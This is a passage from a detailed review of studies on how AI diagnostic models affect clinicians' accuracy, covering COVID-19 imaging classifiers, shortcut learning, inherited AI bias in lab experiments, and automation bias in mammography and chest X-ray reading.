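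Sensitivity, however, fell from 79.0% to 71.4%, while specificity rose from 79.2% to 91.5%. In the 720 readings of COVID-19 scans, the radiologists missed the disease about 55 more times with the model than without it. In the 720 readings of other pneumonias, they wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 about 89 fewer times. Meng and colleagues mention the better accuracy and specificity in their abstract but not the lower sensitivity.

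Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of pneumonia patients have COVID-19. The table applies the two sets of rates to 1,000 patients with pneumonia, assuming radiologists would read scans the same way however common COVID-19 is.

| Share with COVID-19 | Additional missed infections with the model | False alarms avoided | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 117 | +11.3 points |
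| 50% | 38 | 62 | +2.4 points |
| 80% | 61 | 25 | −3.6 points |

Assistance would lower accuracy if more than about 62% of patients had COVID-19. Even at lower rates, the additional missed infections could put contagious patients in open wards.

With the model's help, the German radiologists' sensitivity fell from 88.9% to 83.1% and the Chinese radiologists' fell from 69.2% to 59.7%. The model's own sensitivity on these scans was 72.1%. If the radiologists had simply adopted its answers, that would fit the overall average but not the results for each country, since the Chinese radiologists' sensitivity moved further below the model's. This could happen if a radiologist diagnosed COVID-19 only when she suspected it herself and the model agreed, a rule that misses every infection that either of them misses. The same rule would raise specificity above both, and the Chinese radiologists' specificity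 did rise from 74.7% to 91.7%, compared with 87.2% for the model. This explanation is a guess, since Meng and colleagues do not report how often radiologists changed their answers to match the model's. The radiologists may also have become less inclined to suspect COVID-19 between May and September, whether or not they had a model.

With the model, the eight radiologists' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether they became more confident in the cases they got right. They also agreed with one another more often (a chance-corrected measure of agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.58), but people who see the same advice will agree more even when the advice is wrong.

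Meng and colleagues conclude that assistance was most valuable for difficult cases. They sorted scans by how many of the eight radiologists had read them correctly in the first session. With the model, errors increased slightly on the scans that at least six had read correctly and decreased on the harder ones. Some of this would have happened without the model, because first-session scores depend partly on luck, and very high or low scores would probably move toward the average on a second reading. A group that read the scans twice without the model would have shown how large this effect was.

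### Three radiologists, separately and together

Yang, Lure and colleagues (*Using artificial intelligence to assist radiologists in distinguishing COVID-19*, 2021) tested three radiologists on 185 scans from one hospital in Guangzhou, 86 of them from patients with COVID-19. The unaided session again came first. Each radiologist scored every scan from 0 to 5 for suspicion of COVID-19, and a score above 2.5 counted as a positive diagnosis.

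| | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A (over 20 years' experience) | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Radiologist B (nearly 20 years) | 83.2% | 90.8% |
| Radiologist C (5 to 10 years) | 88.6% | 93.5% |
| All three, scores averaged | 94.1% | 95.1% |

The model alone was 91.4% accurate. The last row of the table gives the accuracy of the radiologists' combined scores, because Yang and colleagues averaged the three scores for each scan before deciding whether it was positive, but their abstract reports it as the radiologists' average accuracy. The average of the three individual accuracies rose from 87.7% to 92.2% with the model's help, so the model helped individuals more than the abstract suggests. The combined scores classified only two more of the 185 scans correctly, and the reported figures imply that they identified four more infections but raised two more false alarms.

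The unaided committee also outscored every individual who had the model's help. It beat Radiologist C by only one scan, so this is weak evidence that consulting two colleagues helps more than using the model. The other reader studies compared only unaided and assisted individuals, so they can't show whether a hospital should get a second opinion on difficult scans from a radiologist or a model, though many hospitals had no spare radiologists in early 2020.

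The comparison group was also unusual, because 56 of the 99 people without COVID-19 had AIDS, which leads to lung infections that most hospitals seldom see. Distinguishing COVID-19 from the pneumonias in an ordinary emergency department might be easier or harder for both radiologists and models.

### The Joint Research Centre's review

For *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*, Kriza, Amenta and colleagues (2021) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for every published comparison of models with human readers on COVID-19 images. They screened 771 articles and found 20 that met their criteria. They excluded eight of these for a high risk of bias in at least two respects, leaving seven studies of CT and five of chest X-rays.

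Only three of the twelve studies, Bai's, Yang's and one by Hongmei Wang and colleagues, tested radiologists with a model's help. The review's tables list Bai's study as "Harrison", the first author's given name, and give its reference standard as a consensus of readers, although a positive PCR test defined the COVID-19 group. In Wang's study, three radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 74.7% to 91.2% with the model, and their specificity rose from 80.3% to 91.9%. That is the largest gain of the three studies, but the main test set had only 18 patients, and a further set from Stanford had 32.

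Kriza and colleagues report these medians for the test sets:

| | Human readers | Model alone | Assisted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.1% | 85% | 91.3% |
| Specificity | 85% | 86.5% | 91.1% |

The columns come from different sets of studies, so comparing them doesn't establish complementary performance. The assisted figures come from at most three studies, all on CT, while the human and model figures also include chest X-rays, which show less detail. In Bai's study, where all three conditions used the same scans, the model alone performed best. Kriza and colleagues judged the studies too different to combine in a meta-analysis.

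The low median sensitivity for human readers also depends on where researchers set the cut-off for a positive diagnosis. In one X-ray study in the review, three experienced radiologists had sensitivities of 42%, 68% and 90%, with specificities of 96%, 85% and 55%. The third radiologist diagnosed COVID-19 more readily than the first but was not obviously better at it. In a Dutch CT study, eight readers had an average sensitivity of 61% but a specificity of 99.7%, because the researchers counted only the highest category of suspicion as positive.

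*Diagnostic Performance in Differentiating COVID-19 from Other Viral Pneumonias on CT Imaging* (Rizzetto, Berta and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect within one set of readings. Four readers rated 220 scans on a five-point scale of suspicion. Their sensitivity was 83% and their specificity 66% if the middle category counted as COVID-19, but 68% and 88% if it counted as another pneumonia. A classifier had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78%, so the researchers' choice of cut-off decides whether it appears more or less sensitive than the readers. On the 43 scans that at least two readers had put in the middle category, the classifier was right 74% of the time and the readers 45% or 55%, depending on the cut-off. Radiologists might most want advice on these scans, but nobody read them with the classifier's help, so the study did not test whether they would take it.

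Kriza and colleagues conclude that AI-supported imaging would be most promising where COVID-19 is common, because it could quickly identify the patients who need attention first. Meng's later results suggest caution, because a model that makes radiologists less sensitive does the most harm where the disease is common.

### How a model can recognize the hospital

All these figures rest on the assumption that a model which separates the two groups of scans has learned something about the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) questioned this assumption for chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. By their definition, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the illness.

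Shortcuts arise from the way researchers assemble data on a new disease. They need many images quickly, so they take the COVID-19 cases from one source and the comparison cases from another, often an older collection. Images from the two sources then differ in many ways unrelated to the lungs. Kriza and colleagues mention text markers on the image, such as those recording the patient's position. Training reduces the model's errors on the labelled images, but it doesn't distinguish signs of disease from signs of the source. If a marker is easier to detect and more consistent than a faint haze in the lung, the model will come to depend on the marker.

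Suppose hospital A supplied 90% of the COVID-19 scans and 10% of the others, and hospital B supplied the rest. A model that simply labelled every scan from A as COVID-19 and every scan from B as not COVID-19 would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Testing the model on held-out scans would not reveal the problem, because those scans would come from the two hospitals in the same proportions. If hospital A then used the model on its pneumonia patients, 20% of whom had COVID-19, the model would label them all as having COVID-19 and be right 20% of the time.

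In worst-case confounding, all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the others from another. Janizek explains in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model trained on such data can learn to recognize the datasets without learning anything about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that many published models were trained on data close to this extreme. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they designed a model representative of dozens of published ones and varied it slightly to produce hundreds of versions. The models performed worse on new datasets, as they would if they had relied on shortcuts.

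A drop in accuracy on new data is a warning, but steady accuracy is not reassuring, because a shortcut may keep working in new hospitals, as DeGrave and colleagues point out. This could have happened in Bai's second test, where the COVID-19 patients all came from a hospital in Yongzhou, China, and the other pneumonia patients all came from the University of Pennsylvania's hospital. A model that only distinguished Chinese scans from American ones would have done very well. The accuracy of 87% on "separate hospitals" is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds, although this doesn't prove that Bai's model used a shortcut. The researchers had removed everything outside the lungs, which rules out text in the margins, but differences in sharpness or slice thickness would have remained, as would signs of age in the lung tissue.

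The test of Yang's model also checked, perhaps unintentionally, whether it had learned only to recognize the hospital a scan came from. All its COVID-19 training cases came from the Guangzhou hospital, and all the patients with other infections came from elsewhere. Every test scan came from Guangzhou. A model that recognized only the hospital would have called all 185 patients positive and had a specificity of zero. Yang's model had a specificity of 91%, so it must have relied largely on something else.

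A radiologist who sees only the score can't make such a check, because a probability of 0.93 looks the same whether it comes from inflamed tissue or from the scanner's settings. If she also sees haze in the lungs, she will naturally assume the model responded to it. If she disagrees with the model, she can't tell whether it has detected something too subtle for her to see or something irrelevant.

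A reader study can also hide the problem. If the test scans contain the same shortcut as the training scans, the model's advice is right, and radiologists who follow it improve their scores. Those who instead trust what they see in the lungs appear to under-rely on the model. Bai's radiologists rejected 6% to 10% of the model's correct answers, and some of those rejections may have reflected good judgment about a model that was less reliable than its score suggested.

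DeGrave and colleagues argue that developers should have to explain a model's predictions before anyone uses it on patients. One common technique is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. A highlighted text marker is clear evidence that the model is using a shortcut, but a model may still be using one when the lungs are highlighted, because the texture there depends on the scanner as well as the disease. Heatmaps are probably more useful to a developer who examines thousands of them than to a radiologist with one patient.

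Better data would help more. Taking both COVID-19 and other scans from every hospital, as Meng's team did for its test, removes the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, but the scan date may still be one. Rizzetto's scans all came from one hospital, but the COVID-19 scans were from March 2020 onwards and the others were from before November 2019. Any change in how the hospital made or processed its scans between those dates could have revealed which group a scan belonged to.

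### Few tools reached patients

By the end of 2020 there were many models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images, but almost no reason to trust them. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19*, a 2021 systematic review, covers 46 studies of diagnosis from chest images, with reported accuracies from 70% to 99.9%. Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT. They found that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flaws in method, underlying biases or both.

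The two reviews are compatible. A shortcut produces the kind of near-perfect accuracy reported in the first, so a very high score on data of mixed origin is, if anything, a reason to check more carefully where the scans came from. Later results were often more modest. In *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis*, software reached a sensitivity of 80.8% but a specificity of only 50%, while a radiologist matched its sensitivity and had clearly better specificity.

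Hospitals seem to have made little use of these tools. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the models DeGrave's team criticized. It does not report whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", though he said nobody had complete information. He said doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a PCR test, and hospitals worried about liability if they relied on such a lightly tested model.

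Faster laboratory tests also removed much of the need for CT classifiers. Rapid tests were already widespread when Rizzetto and colleagues published their comparison in November 2022, but the researchers still thought their classifier could be useful when no test was available, as on some night shifts, or when a test result was unclear or did not fit the scan.

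## Lay people and medical students assisted by a model with a systematic error

Bai's model was wrong on only about five test scans, too few to show how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Researchers who invent both the disease and the model can include as many errors as they need and put them all on one kind of case. Vicente and Matute (2023) did this in three experiments, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, to test whether people would follow a model that always made the same mistake, and whether they would keep making that mistake once they no longer had its help.

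### A disease of coloured cells

Participants looked at pictures of "tissue", each a grid of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells, and decided whether the patient had the fictitious Lindsay syndrome. Half learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule. For simplicity, this section uses the first rule throughout. In each picture, 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the cells were dark. Everyone had to pass a short practice round before starting.

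In Experiment 1, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, ten for each proportion of dark cells. About half of the students saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", supposedly from an AI. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells, which were all labelled positive. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so students could come to see the AI as reliable before it made an error.

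Students with the labels misclassified 2.21 of the ten critical samples on average, compared with 0.69 for students without them. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples. In the terms of the identity, *W* was 78%, meaning that the assisted students overruled most of the model's mistakes, and *R* was close to 100%. Since the unaided students got 93% of the critical samples right, difficulty cannot explain the extra errors. Over all 60 samples, the assisted students were about 96% accurate, the unaided students about 98% and the model 83%. The model was so much less accurate than the students that it could hardly help them.

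The standard deviation in the assisted group was 3.17, larger than the mean, which suggests that many students made few errors or none while a minority followed the model nearly every time. Students who made more errors also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that trust leads people to comply. But they asked for the ratings after the task, and someone who hadn't noticed the model's errors would naturally think it accurate.

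### When the advice stops

Experiment 2 added a second phase. The 199 participants, recruited online, first classified 60 samples, one group with labels and the other without. Both groups then classified another 25 without labels. The assisted group's error rate on critical samples fell from 35% to 18% in the second phase, compared with 5% for the group that had never seen labels.

The second phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had worked with the model called an average of 2.91 of these positive, compared with 2.15 for people who had not. The model had never labelled such a sample, so the people who had worked with it had extended its error to a new kind of case.

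In Experiment 3, 197 people each classified 40 samples with the model and 40 without it, in either order. Practising unaided first did not protect people from the model's errors, as Vicente and Matute had expected it would. Participants who began alone misclassified 7% of the critical samples, then 37% with the model's labels. Those who began with the model misclassified 37% with the labels and 33% afterwards, which was not a statistically significant drop. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed errors in the advice. Knowing that a model makes mistakes is evidently not enough to avoid them, even for people who have just done the task well without it.

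Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the lasting errors. People may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because the errors in Experiment 3 did not fade over the unaided phase and because participants showed the same bias when they classified the ambiguous samples.

A shifted cut-off would explain most of this. The model labelled samples with 40% dark cells positive and samples with 30% negative, so anyone who learned from its labels would place the boundary between 30% and 40% instead of at 50%. They would then call both the critical and the ambiguous samples positive but still classify the rest correctly. Samples with 60% dark cells would become slightly easier to classify because they would be further from the boundary. In the unaided phases of Experiment 3, people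 who had already used the model misclassified 1% of those samples, compared with 4% for people who had not yet used it.

### Medical students

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated Experiment 2 with 86 first- and third-year medical students. The students followed the model's advice about as often as the online participants had, although the researchers had thought future doctors might feel more responsible for a diagnosis and check the advice more carefully.

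| Participants | Critical errors with the model | Critical errors after it stopped | Critical errors of people who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students (Experiment 1) | 22% | no second phase | 7% |
| Online participants (Experiment 2) | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% |
| Online participants, model first (Experiment 3) | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% in both phases |

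The medical students who had used the model also called 76% of the ambiguous samples positive, compared with 39% in the control group.

Vicente and colleagues also report a benefit. On all the other samples, where the advice had been right, former users of the model made almost no errors in the unaided phase, while the control group was wrong about 2% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a modest gain in skill, but the shifted cut-off could equally explain it, since a boundary that produces errors at 40% dark cells prevents them at 60%. The statistical evidence for the gain is also weaker than it looks. The researchers seem to have treated every classification as independent, although one student's answers tend to resemble each other. If they had compared people instead, a difference of two percentage points between groups of 43 could hardly have reached significance.

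Matute is an author of all the studies in this section, and most of them use the same task. However, Vicente and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which people doing other tasks also took on a model's bias.

### Warning people about errors

If people follow a model because they assume it is right, warning them that it can be wrong might help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested two kinds of warning with the same task. In the first of three new experiments, some of the 175 students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but people often react more strongly to a stated loss than to the matching gain. In the other two experiments, with 198 and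 243 online participants, the warning stated more generally that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

| Message before the task | Critical errors with the model | Critical errors after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
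| Second experiment: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment: general warning, no model | 4% | 6% |

The difference between the error framing and the accuracy framing was far from significant, although the error framing did better on average and the abstract presents it as more effective. The only significant difference between groups was in the second half of the assisted phase, when people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who had read no figure. The case for giving an error rate instead of an accuracy rate is therefore weak, though doing so would cost a manufacturer nothing.

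The general warning looked effective in the second experiment, but in the third, a preregistered repetition, it made almost no difference while people were using the model. Vicente and Matute still conclude that it reduced the errors people carried into the unaided phase. Their reason is that the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the model, while the warned group did not. This doesn't show that the warning worked, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. A fall in errors from 24% to 15% would be worthwhile, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it was real. Neither kind of warning detectably changed how former users of the model classified the ambiguous samples.

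These experiments also couldn't test the main risk of a warning, that people will reject good advice, as many did with von Felten's unbalanced model. This is because participants could classify nearly every sample without help, so *R* stayed high however little they trusted the model. Vicente and Matute acknowledge the risk and cite a study in which a bias warning made people trust a fair model less. This loss of trust could easily outweigh the benefit. With a model that is right five times for every time it is wrong, a warning that raised *W* by 12.5 points would gain nothing if it also lowered *R* by 2.5 points.

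The awareness that the AI Act requires of overseers may not be enough by itself either. In the third experiment, the participants who had read a warning minutes earlier that AI can be wrong still got a third of the critical samples wrong.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

None of these participants learned during the main task whether their answers were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians feedback, but on treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

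In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The 105 physicians, who averaged 13 years' experience, treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. At those rates, withholding the drug would prevent about seven recoveries among the 30 patients without the label, and fewer than two among those with it. The physicians rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest. For both groups, the researchers count the correct rating as 50, the difference between the treated and untreated recovery rates.

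In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 physicians treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. These ratings were close to those for the drug that worked. Many physicians may have been reporting how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting how often untreated ones did.

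The label also affected how much the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to estimate how often such patients recover on their own. She could have combined the two groups, but only if she already doubted that the classification meant anything. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been sensible for physicians who knew nothing else about the disease or the drug, but they think the effectiveness ratings should still have followed the outcomes more closely.

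No physicians did the task without labels, so the second experiment cannot show whether the AI made them more likely to believe in a useless drug. Neither experiment can separate the influence of an AI from that of any official-looking category. In an earlier study by the same team, lay people made the same mistakes with a classification that the researchers had not attributed to an AI.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

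Anyone who looked carefully at a critical sample could see that the label was wrong. Vicente and colleagues argue that a model's reading of a lung scan is much harder to check, so more clinicians would probably follow a wrong one. This is a good argument about errors made while the advice is on screen, but it applies less easily to errors made afterwards. To repeat a model's mistake without the model, a person must have learned what triggers it, and in these experiments the trigger was a single visible feature. A radiologist could learn the mistake from a model that overcalls faint haze in the lungs. If the model's errors depend on the scanner's settings, she may follow them while using the model, but she has no visible sign from which to learn when they occur.

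The lasting effect is probably larger than it would be for an experienced clinician, because the disease was invented and participants had learned the correct rule only minutes before the model began to contradict it. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans has much more experience to weigh against the model's labels. Trainees are more like the participants, as was everyone who read chest scans for COVID-19 in early 2020.

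Reliable feedback should shrink both effects, but clinicians often get little of it. If a trainee learns from a model that a certain kind of shadow is harmless, she won't order the biopsy that would prove her wrong. The physicians in Vinas's experiments saw every outcome immediately and were still swayed by the labels. However, a patient's recovery is a less reliable check on a classification than a biopsy is on a diagnosis.

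The participants' answers also had no real consequences. The online participants in the second warning experiment received £1.29 for about 14 minutes' work. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to check her answer, which should reduce errors, at least when she has time. But she may also fear blame for contradicting the system, and Vicente and Matute suggest that this fear could lead people to follow advice they would otherwise reject.

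The experiments are least informative about how long the inherited error lasts. The unaided phase came right after the assisted one, so they measured persistence only over minutes, after ten wrong labels. Outside the laboratory, people might forget the model's rule overnight, or absorb it more deeply over months of use. Deeper absorption would be a narrower problem than general deskilling, because a doctor would misjudge one type of case but could remain good at the rest. Vicente and colleagues recommend testing people again after a break, with tasks that combine several visual cues.

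## Clinicians given wrong advice, with and without explanations

Radiologists who read mammograms know far more that could contradict a wrong label than people who learned about Lindsay syndrome a few minutes earlier. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well that knowledge protects radiologists from wrong labels.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

The 27 radiologists in this experiment put each of 50 mammograms into a BI-RADS category, a standard way of recording how suspicious a breast image looks. The category guides the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to routine screening, but is not itself a diagnosis. The supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram, and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong.

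| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These two columns are *R* and *W* in the identity. *R* is almost the same in all three groups, while *W* more than doubles with experience. At the experiment's 30% error rate, the very experienced radiologists would be about 10 percentage points more accurate overall than the inexperienced ones. With the same *R* and *W*, the gap would be less than 4 points if the system erred 5% of the time. A hospital with an accurate system might see little difference between its junior and senior readers until the system began to make more errors.

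Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Their average bias score on these was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In screening, such errors send healthy women for unnecessary tests.

Like Vicente and Matute's participants, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. A real system could suddenly get worse like this after a faulty update or a change of scanner. But users might catch more errors if a system were wrong 30% of the time from the start, so the 19.8% figure may not apply to a system with a steady error rate.

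The experimenters also chose the errors. A real model is more likely to err on faint or ambiguous findings, where a radiologist has less reason to object, so *W* could be even lower in practice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without the AI. The radiologists scored about 80% on the other mammograms, which is a fair estimate of what they would otherwise have scored on the twelve only if the twelve were no harder.

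RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that average reading time fell during the experiment. The radiologists may have been getting used to the interface or checking less carefully. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* examined this kind of change directly by tracking readers' eyes. When the AI failed to flag cancers, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some errors of omission happen because the reader has not looked at the tumour and so has no evidence for overruling the AI.

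AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts this result with a study published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. The two findings are compatible, since AI advice may affect the accuracy of less experienced readers most, whether the advice is right or wrong.

### The same advice from a person or an AI

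*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters if wrong advice seems to come from an AI. The study recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from a chest X-ray, a short description of the patient and a piece of advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

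Each participant received right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. The researchers randomized which cases came with wrong advice, so the same X-ray appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. Case difficulty therefore cannot explain the results, though it might in Dratsch's experiment.

Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, while the other physicians showed no significant preference. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists diagnosed correctly about 40 percentage points more often with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points more often. No group worked without advice, so these gaps combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice.

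The radiologists' ratings of the advice predicted their behaviour poorly. They rated wrong advice clearly lower than right advice, and AI advice lower than human advice, but they followed AI advice about as readily as human advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that radiologists who say they are sceptical of AI in a survey would catch its mistakes.

About 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice they received, and another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. These shares imply a *W* of about 50% for radiologists and 38% for the others.

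Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who failed both times "susceptible" and think it is important to learn why they are, but two cases are very few for judging a person. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being right each time, luck alone would make about 25% of them right twice and 25% wrong twice. The actual shares are only slightly higher, so the experiment gives little evidence that some radiologists are much more susceptible than others. That may be why none of the traits the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted susceptibility.

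The X-ray seems to have mattered more. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, places where readers are known to miss disease. A physician who does not know to check there has no reason to doubt a report of no abnormality.

*W* alone cannot show whether experts defer less to the model or are better at the task. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates the two more clearly, because its nine readers also assessed the same 20 brain scans without the model. On some scans, the model marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) that was not there. Without the model, inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, moderately experienced readers in 18 and very experienced readers in 19. With the model's false marks, the counts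 were 7, 14 and 19. The three groups were about equally good at recognizing these scans as unremarkable unaided, so the difference must come from how they responded to the marks. With only nine readers, though, one unusually stubborn expert could have affected the result.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A model can be wrong about a whole group of patients, whereas random mistakes are at least spread out. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied this problem in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) and tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice these errors. American regulation similarly relies on professionals being able to review the basis for a recommendation.

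The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read online vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways. A patient could have more than one of these conditions, or none.

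The clinicians all started with two vignettes without a model. The next six included predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the last included advice from a fictitious colleague. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, the model scored each disease from 0 to 100. The 226 clinicians randomized to receive explanations also saw a heatmap whenever a score was 50 or higher, while the other 231 saw only the scores.

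ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, which reproduces the trial's registration, lists three biased models. One gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over, another gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model.

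Accuracy was 73% without a model. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, gives the change in each condition:

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With heatmaps, clinicians' accuracy was 1.5 points higher for the standard model and 2.2 points higher for the biased one. If heatmaps had let clinicians recognize the biased model, they would have helped much more with that model than with the standard one. Even if both small gains are real, clinicians who saw heatmaps still lost most of the accuracy that the others lost because of the bias.

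The biased scores mainly reduced specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3% of the time without a model but only 55.1% of the time with the biased one, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

A hospital could use these figures to estimate what share of its patients a model can be biased against before it lowers clinicians' overall accuracy. With scores alone, the limit would be about 20%, and with heatmaps about 33%. This assumes that the model behaves like the biased one for the affected patients and like the standard one for the rest, and that clinicians respond to each as they did in the experiment. A model biased against people over 80 could therefore seem useful on average in a hospital with mostly younger patients, while making diagnoses worse for those over 80.

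The unaided cases always came first, which weakens the comparison with unaided accuracy because participants may have grown tired or more practised by the later cases. This order does not affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, since they were randomly assigned to those groups. The participants were younger than average for their professions, and none were radiologists, who have more experience with X-rays but would not usually make these treatment decisions.

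### Why a heatmap can fail to expose a bias

A heatmap does not show which property of a highlighted area affected the model's output. In the pneumonia example, the researchers had trained the model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, with a heatmap highlighting the bones, which become less dense with age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

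Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a heatmap centred on the bones should have been enough to make the clinicians suspicious, even if they didn't work out that the model was responding to age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had designed the explanations to be obvious and was surprised that they had so little effect. She has also pointed out that a clinician must understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates. Someone who has rarely used heatmaps may not know how closely the highlighted area should match the diseased area, and may treat a stray patch of colour as a technical quirk.

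The diagnosis was also plausible. If the woman with the cough were 84 instead of 58, her doctor would already suspect pneumonia, and a high score would seem to confirm it. The doctor would have to discard the score because of the heatmap while still taking her own suspicion seriously. It would be easier to look at the X-ray again and find some haze that could pass for pneumonia.

Real biases can be harder to see than this one. As with the COVID-19 models, a heatmap may highlight the lungs even though the model is using something other than the disease. A filter can alter the whole image, so no single area would reveal it. A heatmap that appears only with high scores cannot reveal a bias that makes scores too low. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the Michigan study, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn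 to associate being female with lower risk. Under the experiment's display rule, a woman whose score fell below 50 for that reason would have no heatmap.

Bias, like poor calibration, can't be detected from a single patient's result. A high pneumonia score for one 84-year-old may be correct, even if the model gives every old patient a high score. Researchers use "local" for an explanation of a single output and "global" for an explanation of how the model behaves across patients. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends global explanations for finding systematic bias, for instance by checking whether age or race has a disproportionate influence on a model's results.

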